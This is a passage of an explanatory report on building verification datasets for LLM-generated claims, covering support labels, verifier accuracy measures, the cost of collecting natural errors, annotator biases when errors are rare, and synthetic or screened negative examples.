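# Verification datasets with synthetic negative examples: why natural errors are costly to collect and when LLM-modified documents can be trusted

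## What a verification dataset contains and what counts as a negative example

A verification dataset pairs each claim with a document and a label that records whether the document supports the claim. Researchers use such datasets to train and test programs that check the output of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs sometimes write fluent statements that have no basis, an error called hallucination. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches for relevant documents, then writes its answer from them and attaches citations. The citations help a reader only if the cited passages contain what the answer attributes to them.

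*CITECHECK* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese dataset for this kind of check, gives a simple example. A user asks whether the airline will weigh a 20-inch carry-on suitcase. The RAG system answers that a checked bag may weigh no more than 50 kilograms and that each passenger may carry on no more than 5 kilograms. It cites two passages, one for each limit.

The statement is the *claim*, and the cited text is the *document*. The pair is a *positive example* because the two passages together support everything in the claim. If they left any part of it unsupported, the pair would be a *negative example*. A *verifier* is the person or model that makes this judgment. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small verifier models, defines a verifier as a function $M(D, c)$ that returns 1 if the document $D$ supports the claim $c$ and 0 if it does not.

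Even in this easy case, the label depends on what counts as the document. *MiniCheck* counts a claim as supported only if at least one document supports it on its own. The baggage claim needs both passages, so it would be labeled negative unless someone first joined them into one document. Xu and colleagues told their annotators to judge the cited documents together, which makes the claim positive.

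Annotators also need a test for "support". *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed one in which annotators put "According to the document" in front of the claim and ask whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. The test allows some inference. A paragraph with George Harrison's birth date (February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968) supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, even though his age does not appear in it. Annotators cannot apply the test to "He was 25 years old" until someone fills in who and when, so claims in a dataset have to stand alone or come with their context.

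### Contradicted, unmentioned and partly supported claims

The baggage claim forms a negative example when it is paired with a passage that does not fully support it. A passage that sets the carry-on limit at 7 kilograms would contradict the claim, one about check-in times would not mention weight limits, and the passage on checked bags, cited alone, would support only half of the claim.

Genuine errors tend to be less obvious than these. In one negative example from Xu and colleagues, the RAG system generates the claim that a hologram with a missing piece shows an incomplete image, but the cited passage describes ordinary photographs this way and contrasts them with holograms. In another, the system describes a building as structurally sound after a lightning strike and cites a news item that covers the flash and the bang but not the building's condition.

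*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) uses $R \models c$ to mean that a reference text $R$ gives sufficient evidence for a claim $c$. A claim is unsupported if $R \not\models c$. It is contradicted if $R \models \neg c$ as well, a stronger condition that many unsupported claims don't meet.

In practice, it is hard to separate claims that the evidence refutes from claims that it doesn't settle. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), an early large dataset of claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia, used the labels Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo. One claim was that Shakira is Canadian, and the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. Because people can hold two citizenships, the guidance was to choose NotEnoughInfo, even though the sentence seems to refute the claim. If the only labels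 are supported and not supported, annotators don't have to make this distinction, because the pair is negative either way.

Other projects use finer-grained labels. In the RAG track of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems, assessors grade each answer sentence against its cited passage on a three-step scale (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). *Peerify* (2026) checks what peer reviewers write about a manuscript, and *Understanding before verifying* (2026) checks citations between scientific papers. Their labels correspond roughly as follows.

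| Scheme | Fully supported | Contradicted | Not mentioned | Partly supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorne and colleagues | Supported | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo | no separate label |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Full Support | no separate label | No Support | Partial Support |
| *Peerify* | Supported | Not Supported | Not Determined | Partially Supported |
| *Understanding before verifying* | Accurate | Contradicted, Misreported | Unrelated, Peripheral | Partially Supported |

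Only the "Fully supported" column counts as positive here, a strict rule that matters most for partly supported claims. If a reviewer writes that a method beats all baselines, but the paper shows it beating only most of them, the claim is partly supported in *Peerify* and negative under the two-way label. *Understanding before verifying* grades this kind of overstatement as a minor error, and TREC's scoring gives it half credit. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) found that human assessors and LLM judges disagreed mainly over partly supported sentences. Two teams could therefore report quite different numbers of negatives for the same output without either having made a mistake.

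### Support and truth

A verifier compares a claim with a document and does not determine whether the claim is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other evaluations.

The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 New York Times story that the paper reprinted, shows how the two come apart. AI Overviews are the generated summaries above Google's search results. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's system answered 1987 and linked to three pages. The museum opened on May 11, 1986. One of the links led to a Facebook post by Marley's daughter, with photos of a visit and no opening date. If the overview had given the correct year and cited only that post, its claim would have been true but unsupported, and so a negative example. (Another link led to a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. It is not obvious how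 an annotator should label either year against that page.)

Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, provided the opposite case when he published a blog post naming himself the winner of a South Dakota hot-dog eating championship that never took place. A day later, Google's search was citing his victory. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) also lists ChatGPT among the systems that repeated a BBC journalist's invented facts. The claim that Germain won is a positive example when paired with his blog post, even though it is false.

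True but unsupported answers are common. The startup Oumi, whose analysis was behind the newspaper story, found that about 91% of AI Overviews in early 2026 answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources. Part of the gap arises because Oumi checked only the answer to the question for correctness but checked every claim in the overview for support. LLM judges did most of the checking, with a small sample checked by hand, and Google disputes the choice of test questions. The gap is so wide that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

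*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) tests what LLMs write about a place from a short data brief, and sorts each claim by its source and by its correctness. A correct neighbourhood name that does not appear in the brief is classed as "recall", and an invented number of transit stations as "hallucination". Both are negative examples in a verification dataset. The paper has no category for a claim that repeats an error in the brief, because it follows the brief when the brief conflicts with the facts.

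Confusing support with factual correctness produces wrong labels. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 question-answer pairs for factual correctness, then compared those labels with automatic ones. Methods that tested for support from a short reference answer tended to mark true additional details as hallucinations. Prompting the judge to assess correctness brought the labels closer to the human ones for most combinations of judge and answering model. Their criticism applies to benchmarks meant to measure truth, and they accept that support is often the right target for RAG and summarization.

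### Natural, induced and synthetic negatives

Negative examples also differ in origin. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, sorts them into three classes on that basis.

A *natural negative* is an unsupported claim that a system or author produced in ordinary use, without anyone planning the mistake, and that somebody found afterwards. The hologram error is an example.

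An *induced negative* is also a genuine error by a system, but the dataset's builders set up conditions that made errors more likely. Belikova and Rykov call this class "semi-natural". Their examples are PsiloQA, whose builders withheld the context that a model needed to answer the question, and HaluEval-Wild, whose builders selected real user queries that were likely to cause errors. The kinds of error that these conditions provoke are overrepresented in the resulting dataset.

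A *synthetic negative* is one that somebody made on purpose, by altering the claim or the document. If an editor changed the 5 kilograms in the baggage example's cited passage to 7, the result would be a synthetic negative, even though a real system wrote the claim.

Researchers don't agree on terms. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) uses "deliberately induced" for datasets such as HaluEval, whose builders instructed ChatGPT to write plausible but wrong answers. Belikova and Rykov class HaluEval as synthetic, and this report follows their terms. Ren and colleagues also use a stricter definition of "authentic" that requires errors from real conversations with users, and they object even to genuine errors if researchers collected the questions.

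### Four measures of a verifier

Suppose a verifier reads 100 examples, 10 of them negative, and flags those it judges unsupported.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative examples | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Positive examples | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

- The *detection rate* is the share of negative examples that the verifier flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of positive examples that it wrongly flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
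- The *precision of flags* is the share of flagged examples that really are unsupported: 8 of 17, or 47%.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of negatives flagged and the share of positives accepted: (80% + 90%) / 2, or 85%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all judgments that are right, is 89% here. A verifier that never flags anything would score 90%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

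Precision depends heavily on how common negatives are. If the same verifier reads 50 negatives and 50 positives, it flags 40 of the negatives and 5 of the positives, and its precision rises from 47% to 89%, while its detection rate, false alarm rate and balanced accuracy stay the same. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for this reason. In one of their cases, 8.3% of the examples were violations. One judge caught 76% of them with a false alarm rate of 15%, and a more cautious judge caught 57% with a rate of 8%. The cautious judge has the higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%), but the other has the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). Collot, Fraser and colleagues want to compare error rates between models. Someone who has to read every flag might reasonably prefer the cautious judge.

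A verifier's average accuracy can also obscure a large gap between its accuracy on positive and negative examples. On the *CITECHECK* test set, which is half positive and half negative, the LLM DeepSeek-v3 had a balanced accuracy of 69.4%. It accepted 99.4% of the supported statements but rejected only 39.4% of the unsupported ones.

In this report, a positive example is always a supported claim, but many papers on error detection use "positive" for the error. Ren and colleagues treat hallucinated responses as the positive class, and *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of errors in generated code, does the same when it reports precision and recall. In those papers, "recall" or "true positive rate" means the detection rate, "false positive rate" means the false alarm rate, and "precision" means the precision of flags.

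### Why builders want many negatives

Part of the reason is that if 95 of every 100 training examples are positive, a model can get 95% of them right by accepting everything, and it sees few examples of missing support to learn from. Natural negatives are scarce because good systems make few unsupported claims. *MiniCheck* notes that datasets of real errors are mostly used only for testing, because annotating them is hard to scale.

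The other reason is measurement, because the detection rate is a proportion of the negatives alone and its margin of error depends on their number $n$. For a measured rate $p$, the usual 95% margin is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a detection rate of 80%, the margin is roughly 25 percentage points with 10 negatives (the formula is crude for so few), 8 points with 100, and 3.5 points with the 500 in the *CITECHECK* test set. Halving the margin takes four times as many negatives, and adding positives doesn't reduce it. A perfect score on a small set can also mislead. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in peer reviews, one detector caught all 20 natural errors, but a detector with a true detection rate of 86% would do that about one time in twenty.

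## What it costs to collect natural errors

To collect natural negatives, dataset builders take a system's ordinary output and pay annotators to check claims until they have found enough unsupported ones. They spend most of the money on claims that turn out to be supported. If a share $p$ of the claims is unsupported (the natural error rate), annotators check $1/p$ claims on average to find each negative, which costs $c/p$ at a price of $c$ per label. Finding $k$ negatives takes $k/p$ labels on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k(1-p)}/p$.

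At 50 cents a label, roughly what Xu and colleagues paid, 500 negatives cost the following:

| Natural error rate | Average number of labels | Standard deviation | Total cost (dollars) | Cost per negative (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,667 | 62 | 833 | 1.67 |
| 9% | 5,556 | 237 | 2,778 | 5.56 |
| 1.7% | 29,412 | 1,304 | 14,706 | 29.41 |
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 4,461 | 50,000 | 100.00 |

Random variation has little effect on the total cost, since the standard deviation is never more than 5% of it. A wrong estimate of the error rate matters far more. A builder who budgets for a rate of 9% but finds a rate of 1.7% will run out of money with about 95 negatives instead of 500. Checking the estimate beforehand also adds to the cost. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies to AI drafts the standard statistical result that being 95% confident an error rate is below $q$ takes about $3/q$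 checks in a row without an error. For a rate of 0.5%, that is about 600 claims.

Some of the labels on supported claims are useful, because a dataset needs positives too. But at a 9% error rate, annotators confirm about ten positives for every negative, and a balanced dataset can use only one of those ten. Xu and colleagues, who wanted thousands of negatives for training, estimated that getting 7,000 from a system with a 10% error rate would take about 70,000 labels, or $35,000 at 50 cents each.

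### Measured error rates

For answers with citations, Xu and colleagues' human labels come closest to the strict definition of a negative. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes FACT's figures for commercial systems. FACT is a framework that tests whether a cited web page supports the claim.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source "deep research" systems. In these systems, some LLM agents search the web and summarize what they find, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final cited report. The researchers sampled between 110 and 200 sentences from most of the agents and had GPT-5 mini check each one against that agent's own inputs.

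Human authors make such errors as well. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies of whether medical publications represent their sources correctly. They use "quotation" to mean any claim with a reference, not only a verbatim quote. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of 4,000 Arabic answers, and *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a small set of hard questions for AI coding assistants, counted whole responses instead.

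| Source | Output checked | Unit | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Chinese RAG answers | Statement | Cited passages together do not fully support it | about 9% |
| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* | Claude with search; OpenAI Deep Research | Claim and cited page | Page does not support the claim | 6%; 22% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Written summaries of single documents, two systems | Sentence | Unsupported content or a citation fault | 0.9%; 14.9% |
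| Hirsch and colleagues | Orchestrators of three systems | Sentence | Unsupported content or a citation fault | 16.8% to 92.5% |
| Baethge and Jergas | Medical publications | Quotation | Each study's own definition | 16.9% (8.0% serious) |
| *HalluTruthQA-4K* | Arabic answers | Whole response | Factual error | 44.7% |
| *RubberDuckBench* | Coding assistants | Whole response | Invented information | 58.3% |

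The whole-response rates are much higher than 9%, but a similar error rate per claim could produce them. If a response contains $n$ claims and each is independently unsupported with probability $p$, the chance of at least one unsupported claim is $1-(1-p)^n$. With ten claims and $p$ = 9%, that is 61%. The coding assistants' 58.3% would be consistent with an error rate of about 8% per claim if their answers had ten claims each. In practice errors cluster, so the same response rate implies a somewhat higher claim rate. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, 396 of the 1,789 faulty answers contained more than one error.

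Sentences fall in between, because one sentence can contain several claims. Single words are at the other extreme. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined several datasets in which annotators had marked the exact words that were wrong or unsupported. In one set of summaries, written by models that predate today's LLMs, annotators marked 46.6% of the words but marked at least one word in 91% of the summaries.

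Annotating a larger unit, such as a whole response, doesn't make negatives cheaper. Checking all ten claims in a response takes ten times the work of checking one, so each unsupported claim still costs $c/p$.

Error rates in the same unit can still differ because of how the denominator is counted. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 25.4% error rate from an earlier meta-analysis of medical quotations. Baethge and Jergas have since recalculated the rate from the same 28 studies and got 17.0%. Some of the studies had reported only how many references they checked, but papers often cite a reference more than once, so Baethge and Jergas assumed 1.56 quotations per reference in those studies. This enlarged the denominator and lowered the rate.

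Labeling rules also differ. Many of the medical studies count citing a review article for a finding first reported elsewhere as an error, even though the review may well support the claim. Many of the orchestrators' mistakes in Hirsch and colleagues' analysis are citation faults, such as a correct sentence with no citation, which leaves no document to pair with the sentence. In one of the three systems, hallucinations made up only about 31% of the orchestrator's errors that reached the final report. Fabricated web addresses (3% to 13% of those cited, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations*) also leave no document to pair with the claim, and the error rate depends on whether the evaluator counts or drops them.

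Some of these figures are also based on very few errors. The 0.9% rate comes from one faulty sentence out of 110, so the true rate could be as high as 5%. At 50 cents a label, a builder collecting errors from that summarizer couldn't predict whether each negative would cost 10 dollars or several hundred.

### Better systems and harder tasks

Since the cost per negative is $c/p$, halving a system's error rate doubles the cost of each error collected from it to test a verifier. Error rates can fall quickly. *HalluHard* (2026) counted incorrect references in answers to research questions and found 299 for GPT-5 but 166 for its successor, GPT-5.2. With the models' "thinking" mode on, the count fell from 223 to 152. If both models cited about the same number of references, each wrong reference became 1.8 times as expensive to find without thinking and 1.5 times with it.

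Builders can get more errors by choosing harder tasks, but those usually need better-paid annotators. One such task is turning a business problem described in words into a mathematical optimization model and the code to solve it. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that for some LLMs, up to 31.1% of the answers that reached the correct optimal value still misrepresented the problem, for instance by changing "exactly two" to "at most two". Because a quick look at the final number misses these errors, specialists in operations research had to label all 6,292 outputs by comparing the problem, the formulas and the code.

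If moving to a harder task raises the error rate from 1.7% to 30%, the cost per negative falls from $29.41 to $1.67, assuming each label costs 50 cents. The saving disappears if a label on the harder task costs $8.82, which pays for about nine minutes of work at $60 an hour. Reading a mathematical model and its code could easily take that long.

### How rarity spoils the labels

So far the arithmetic has assumed perfect annotators. Real ones have a detection rate $d$ and a false alarm rate $f$, like any other verifier. Of all the claims they read, they correctly reject a share $dp$ and wrongly reject a share $f(1-p)$. The share of the collected "negatives" that are really supported claims is therefore

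$$\frac{f(1-p)}{dp+f(1-p)}.$$

If annotators catch 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly reject 3% of supported ones, about 25% of the claims they reject are actually supported when 9% of all claims are unsupported. That share rises to about 66% when only 1.7% of all claims are unsupported. Mislabeling is much rarer among the claims they accept, of which only about 1% are unsupported in the 9% case.

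The obvious remedy is to have someone else reread every rejected claim and keep only those that both people reject. If the second reader is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, the results are:

| Natural error rate | False "negatives" after one reading | After two readings | Cost per true negative with two readings (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 0.3% | 2.66 |
| 9% | 25% | 1% | 7.60 |
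| 1.7% | 66% | 6% | 37.94 |
| 0.5% | 87% | 18% | 127.70 |

Rereading itself is cheap because it covers only the rejected claims. To get 500 true negatives, the second reader rereads about 740 claims ($371) at an error rate of 9% and about 1,630 claims ($813) at 1.7%. Most of the cost increase over the first table comes from having annotators read more claims to replace true negatives that one of the two readers misses.

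Errors in repeated checks of the same item are probably not independent. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 instances that a verifier had flagged in answers about heart disease. Only 284 (47%) were true hallucinations, and 235 (39%) were verifier errors. The rest were mostly cases where the answer differed from one source or one version of the guidelines. The experiment had four arms, so the same item could receive up to four flags. True hallucinations made up 26% of the items with one flag and 56% of the items with four. Repeated flags are therefore informative, but a third of the items with four flags were still verifier errors, probably because the same verifier misread the same wording each time. Two human readers working from the same unclear guideline could also make the same mistake.

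A 90% detection rate may also be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. The physicians reviewed whole messages, so annotators who check one claim at a time should do better. Still, at a detection rate of 30% and an error rate of 9%, half of the "negatives" collected after one reading would be mislabeled, and finding each true one would take three times as many labels as at 90%.

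### Whether people miss more errors when errors are rare

The calculation above also holds the annotators' accuracy fixed as errors become rarer. Psychologists have good evidence that accuracy changes, although most of that evidence comes from studies of people looking at images.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as finding a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. In studies of this effect, the miss rate typically rises from about 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become rare. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the pooled effect is probably somewhat inflated, but there is little doubt about its direction.

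Hiring more annotators doesn't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students labeled images of white blood cells as normal or as "blasts", a possible sign of leukemia. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate. If each voter independently recognizes a blast with probability $r$, a majority of three recognizes it with probability $r^3+3r^2(1-r)$, which is lower than $r$ whenever $r$ is below one half.

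Comparing a claim with a document is perhaps more like comparing two fingerprints. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, forensic science trainees and novices missed 13% of targets when targets were common and 29% when targets made up half of the pairs. Trainees and novices did not differ significantly.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rare, people who received no feedback started calling more of the purplish ones blue, while people who learned after each answer whether they were right missed more blue dots. In the paper's own experiments with blood cells, both novices and medical professionals missed more blasts when blasts became rare and they received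 feedback. Without feedback, rarity had little or no effect.

It is hard to say whether rare errors would lead claim annotators to flag more claims or fewer. Annotators usually get no feedback on individual labels, and the border between supported and partly supported is blurry. Under these conditions, people tend to widen the category they are looking for. But people who know that targets are rare can become reluctant to report them even without feedback, and annotators may well know that they are checking a good system. At an error rate of 1.7%, raising the false alarm rate from 3% to 5% would increase the share of supported claims among those labeled as negatives after one reading from 66% to 76%. If annotators instead became cautious, with a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 1%, that share would fall to 54%, but they would have to read 80% more claims to find each true negative.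 None of these experiments had people check claims against documents, so the sizes of these shifts are guesses.

Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy, on a platform where people compete for prizes by labeling medical images. Only 20% of the unlabeled images showed blasts. People also labeled images with known answers, mixed in with the rest, and got feedback on those. When half of these known images showed blasts instead of 20%, people missed fewer blasts among the unlabeled images but raised more false alarms. That seems worthwhile for collecting natural negatives, because rereading a false alarm costs 50 cents, while replacing a missed negative costs nearly 30 dollars when only 1.7% of items are negatives. The known examples could even be synthetic negatives. Another approach kept the share of blasts among the known images at 20% but asked for probabilities instead of yes or no, averaged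 nine people's answers and corrected the averages using the known images. The resulting labels missed about 9% of blasts, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

Task design also affects how many errors annotators catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to supply the right value whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. A project that requires a written reason for each "unsupported" label, but not for each "supported" one, could well have the same problem.

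An LLM that replaces human annotators may also miss more errors when it expects them to be rare. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs with nine figures each against company filings. When its instructions gave an error rate a tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment used a single model with explicit costs in its prompt, but it's a reason not to tell an LLM judge that errors are rare.

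### When a synthetic negative is cheaper

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic errors in its benchmark because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to annotate, and vary between models. The benchmark contains 42,980 pairs of correct and altered examples. At an error rate of 9% and 50 cents a label, collecting the same number of natural negatives would cost about $239,000.

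A synthetic negative has a different cost structure. Someone pays $g$ to generate an edit and $v$ to check it, and a share $a$ of the edits passes the check, so each usable negative costs $(g+v)/a$. Setting this equal to $c/p$ gives the acceptance rate at which the two methods cost the same:

$$a^*=\frac{p\,(g+v)}{c}.$$

Xu and colleagues spent at most 2.6 cents per LLM edit. If checking an edit costs 50 cents, the same as labeling a claim, the break-even share of usable edits, $a^*$, is only about 5% higher than the natural error rate, $p$. Editing is therefore cheaper when more than about 9.5% of edits are usable at a natural error rate of 9%, or more than about 1.8% at a rate of 1.7%. If 70% of edits are usable, a synthetic negative costs 75 cents. A natural negative would cost the same only if about two thirds of the system's claims were unsupported.

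This leaves out some costs of editing. Each edit starts from a claim that annotators have already found to be supported. Getting one costs about 55 cents at an error rate of 9%, unless the project needed that label anyway. Checking an edit can also take longer than checking an ordinary claim, because other parts of the document may still support the claim. If the builder pays for the starting claim and checking takes twice as long, the break-even acceptance rate rises from 9.5% to 28%, which is still easy for an LLM editor to reach.

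Liu and colleagues call gathering naturally occurring wrong citations "time-consuming and resource-intensive", and the wrong citations in their dataset, VeriCite, are deliberate distortions. The dataset contains 1,453 scientific citations, 949 of them incorrect, and researchers did all of the annotation by hand. For part of the dataset, they turned existing questions and answers about papers into correct citations, distorted those and wrote an explanation of each error. Liu and colleagues also searched published papers for real cases and found examples of every error type except the catch-all "Other", but used them to validate their categories.

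If a distortion takes a researcher five minutes at 60 dollars an hour and checking it costs 50 cents, the negative costs 5.50 dollars even if every distortion is usable. That is almost exactly the price of a natural negative at an error rate of 9%, so distorting citations by hand would save nothing. At 1.7% it would still save more than 80%. (Scientific citations probably cost more than 50 cents to check, which would tip the comparison back toward distortion.)

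These break-even points assume that a synthetic negative is worth as much as a natural one. If it is worth only a fraction $w$ as much, the break-even acceptance rate rises to $a^*/w$. At an error rate of 9% and with 70% of edits accepted, LLM editing is still cheaper if a synthetic negative is worth at least 14% of a natural one. This reasoning applies to training data, where more examples can make up for weaker ones, but not to test sets. If edited errors are easier to detect than natural ones, the measured detection rate will be too high, and adding more edited errors will narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

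## Finding or provoking more genuine errors

Dataset builders who don't want to write errors themselves can try to reduce the cost of collecting genuine ones. Each natural negative costs $c/p$, where $c$ is the cost of labeling a claim and $p$ is the error rate, so they can either look where errors are more common or find claims that cost almost nothing to label.

Question-answering datasets make wrong answers easy to label, because each question comes with a document and a known correct answer. For *CoverBench*, Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) gave three LLMs questions from five such datasets, on subjects such as company finances and statistics. They compared each answer with the known one by exact match and with an LLM judge. If both checks found a difference, they turned the question and the wrong answer into a statement labeled unsupported. Nobody had to search the document, often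 a long report full of tables, to establish the label. The method needs questions with short, definite answers, so it probably yields wrong figures and names more often than the overstatements and loose citations found in RAG answers.

Jacovi and colleagues then kept 733 of roughly 7,000 examples, aiming for hard ones. Keeping the examples that verifiers get wrong would also have concentrated labeling errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong and a verifier judges 90% of the pairs correctly, 32% of its apparent mistakes are labeling errors. They instead showed models the claims without the documents and kept claims that the models guessed wrong, because a wrong guess made without the document is no sign of a bad label. They also kept examples on which the models gave different answers. Verifiers scored 3 to 7 points lower on the final set than on a random subset. Jacovi and colleagues also report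 scores for the models that supplied the wrong answers or helped with the selection, but mark those scores as unreliable.

### Provoking errors

Withholding the document raises the error rate. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, used this method to build PsiloQA, a dataset that covers 14 languages. GPT-4o writes questions and reference answers from a Wikipedia passage, and 24 other LLMs answer the questions from memory. GPT-4o then compares each answer with the passage and the reference answer and marks the words that don't agree with them. Filters remove refusals and questions that make no sense without the passage.

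About four in five of the roughly 70,000 remaining answers contain an error. Rykov and colleagues put the cost of the labeling at $535, less than a cent per answer. They also had three people mark errors in 100 of the English answers. GPT-4o's markings had a 71% overlap with the three people's combined markings, not far below the 77% overlap between individual people.

A model that answers from memory tends to get a name, date or number wrong, and most of the marked errors in PsiloQA are shorter than five words. Such a model can't misread the source passage because it isn't given one, but a RAG system can, as in the hologram example.

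Builders can also choose questions that models are likely to get wrong. To build *HaluEval-Wild*, Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) started from about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. They looked for replies with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", which suggest a difficult question, and trained a classifier to find similar questions. The classifier selected 8,067. GPT-4 sorted these into five types, and people checked the sorting. Zhu and colleagues discarded every question that Alpaca, an early and weak chatbot, answered without hallucinating, and stopped when they had 100 questions of each type.

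On the resulting 500 questions, Alpaca hallucinated 99.2% of the time, GPT-3.5-Turbo 35.5% and GPT-4-Turbo 18.6%. Alpaca's rate is so high mostly because the filter had removed the questions it could handle. At 50 cents a label, finding an error would cost 50 cents with Alpaca and $2.69 with GPT-4-Turbo, but Alpaca's errors are of little use for testing a verifier on modern systems. The questions are also unusual, because two of the five types ask for things a text model can't supply, such as images or real-time information, and many of the questions have no document that could support an answer.

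*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) chose 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, without looking at how any model answered them, and collected answers from eleven LLMs. Of the claims that annotators could settle, 21% were wrong. That is a high rate, but the claims had no existing verdicts, and checking each one against web sources cost about $7.50. Finding one refuted claim cost about $57. Claims that the sources neither supported nor refuted are also negatives here, and when they are included, the cost per negative falls to about $18.

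### Labeling only what a screen flags

A builder can also leave the system and its questions alone and use an automatic verifier as a screen, so that people read only the claims it flags. Suppose that 9% of claims are unsupported and that the screen has a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%. For 10,000 claims, the result is:

| | Unsupported | Supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 630 | 455 | 1,085 |
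| Not flagged | 270 | 8,645 | 8,915 |

About 58% of the flagged claims are real errors, so finding each negative takes 1.7 labels instead of 11, and 500 negatives cost about $430 instead of $2,778. The saving is larger when errors are rarer. At an error rate of 1.7%, only 19% of the flagged claims are real errors, but finding each negative takes 5 labels instead of 59.

Real screens can be less helpful. For part of *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Reddy and colleagues (2023) kept only ChatGPT answers in which an automatic checker had found support for fewer than 20% of the claims. Of the 55 such answers in the final dataset, 24 contained a factual error. The other 39 answers came from hallucinations that users had posted on Twitter and from the team's own brainstorming, and 38 of them contained a factual error.

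The larger problem is that the 270 errors the screen misses never enter the dataset. On a test built from the other 630, the screen has a detection rate of 100%, although its true rate is 70%. Its score on the positive examples depends on where the builder gets them, so the test is a poor measure of the screen. If they come from the unflagged claims, the screen gets them all right and has a perfect score. If they are the 455 false alarms, it gets them all wrong.

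Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test is above some threshold, so they rarely learn which men below the threshold have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that giving the definitive examination only to patients who test positive makes both the test's detection rate and its false alarm rate look too high.

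The errors that a screen misses can also differ in kind from those it catches. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a small LLM to find remote jobs among 35,618 job postings. Its flags were nearly all correct, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, which a check of only the flagged postings would not have revealed. It tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once. The missed jobs paid about 8% more than comparable jobs that it caught. A screen for unsupported claims could easily have the same weakness with long documents, and a dataset built from its flags would then contain too few errors from such documents.

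### Sampling the claims that the screen did not flag

The repair is to label a random share of the unflagged claims too, and to let each of them stand for the ones nobody read. If claim $i$ had a chance $\pi_i$ of selection, its weight is $1/\pi_i$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the claim is unsupported, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the verifier being tested flags it. The estimated detection rate over the labeled sample $S$ is

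$$\hat d=\frac{\sum_{i\in S} y_i v_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in S} y_i/\pi_i}.$$

The denominator estimates the number of unsupported claims in the whole output, and the numerator estimates how many of them the verifier catches. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

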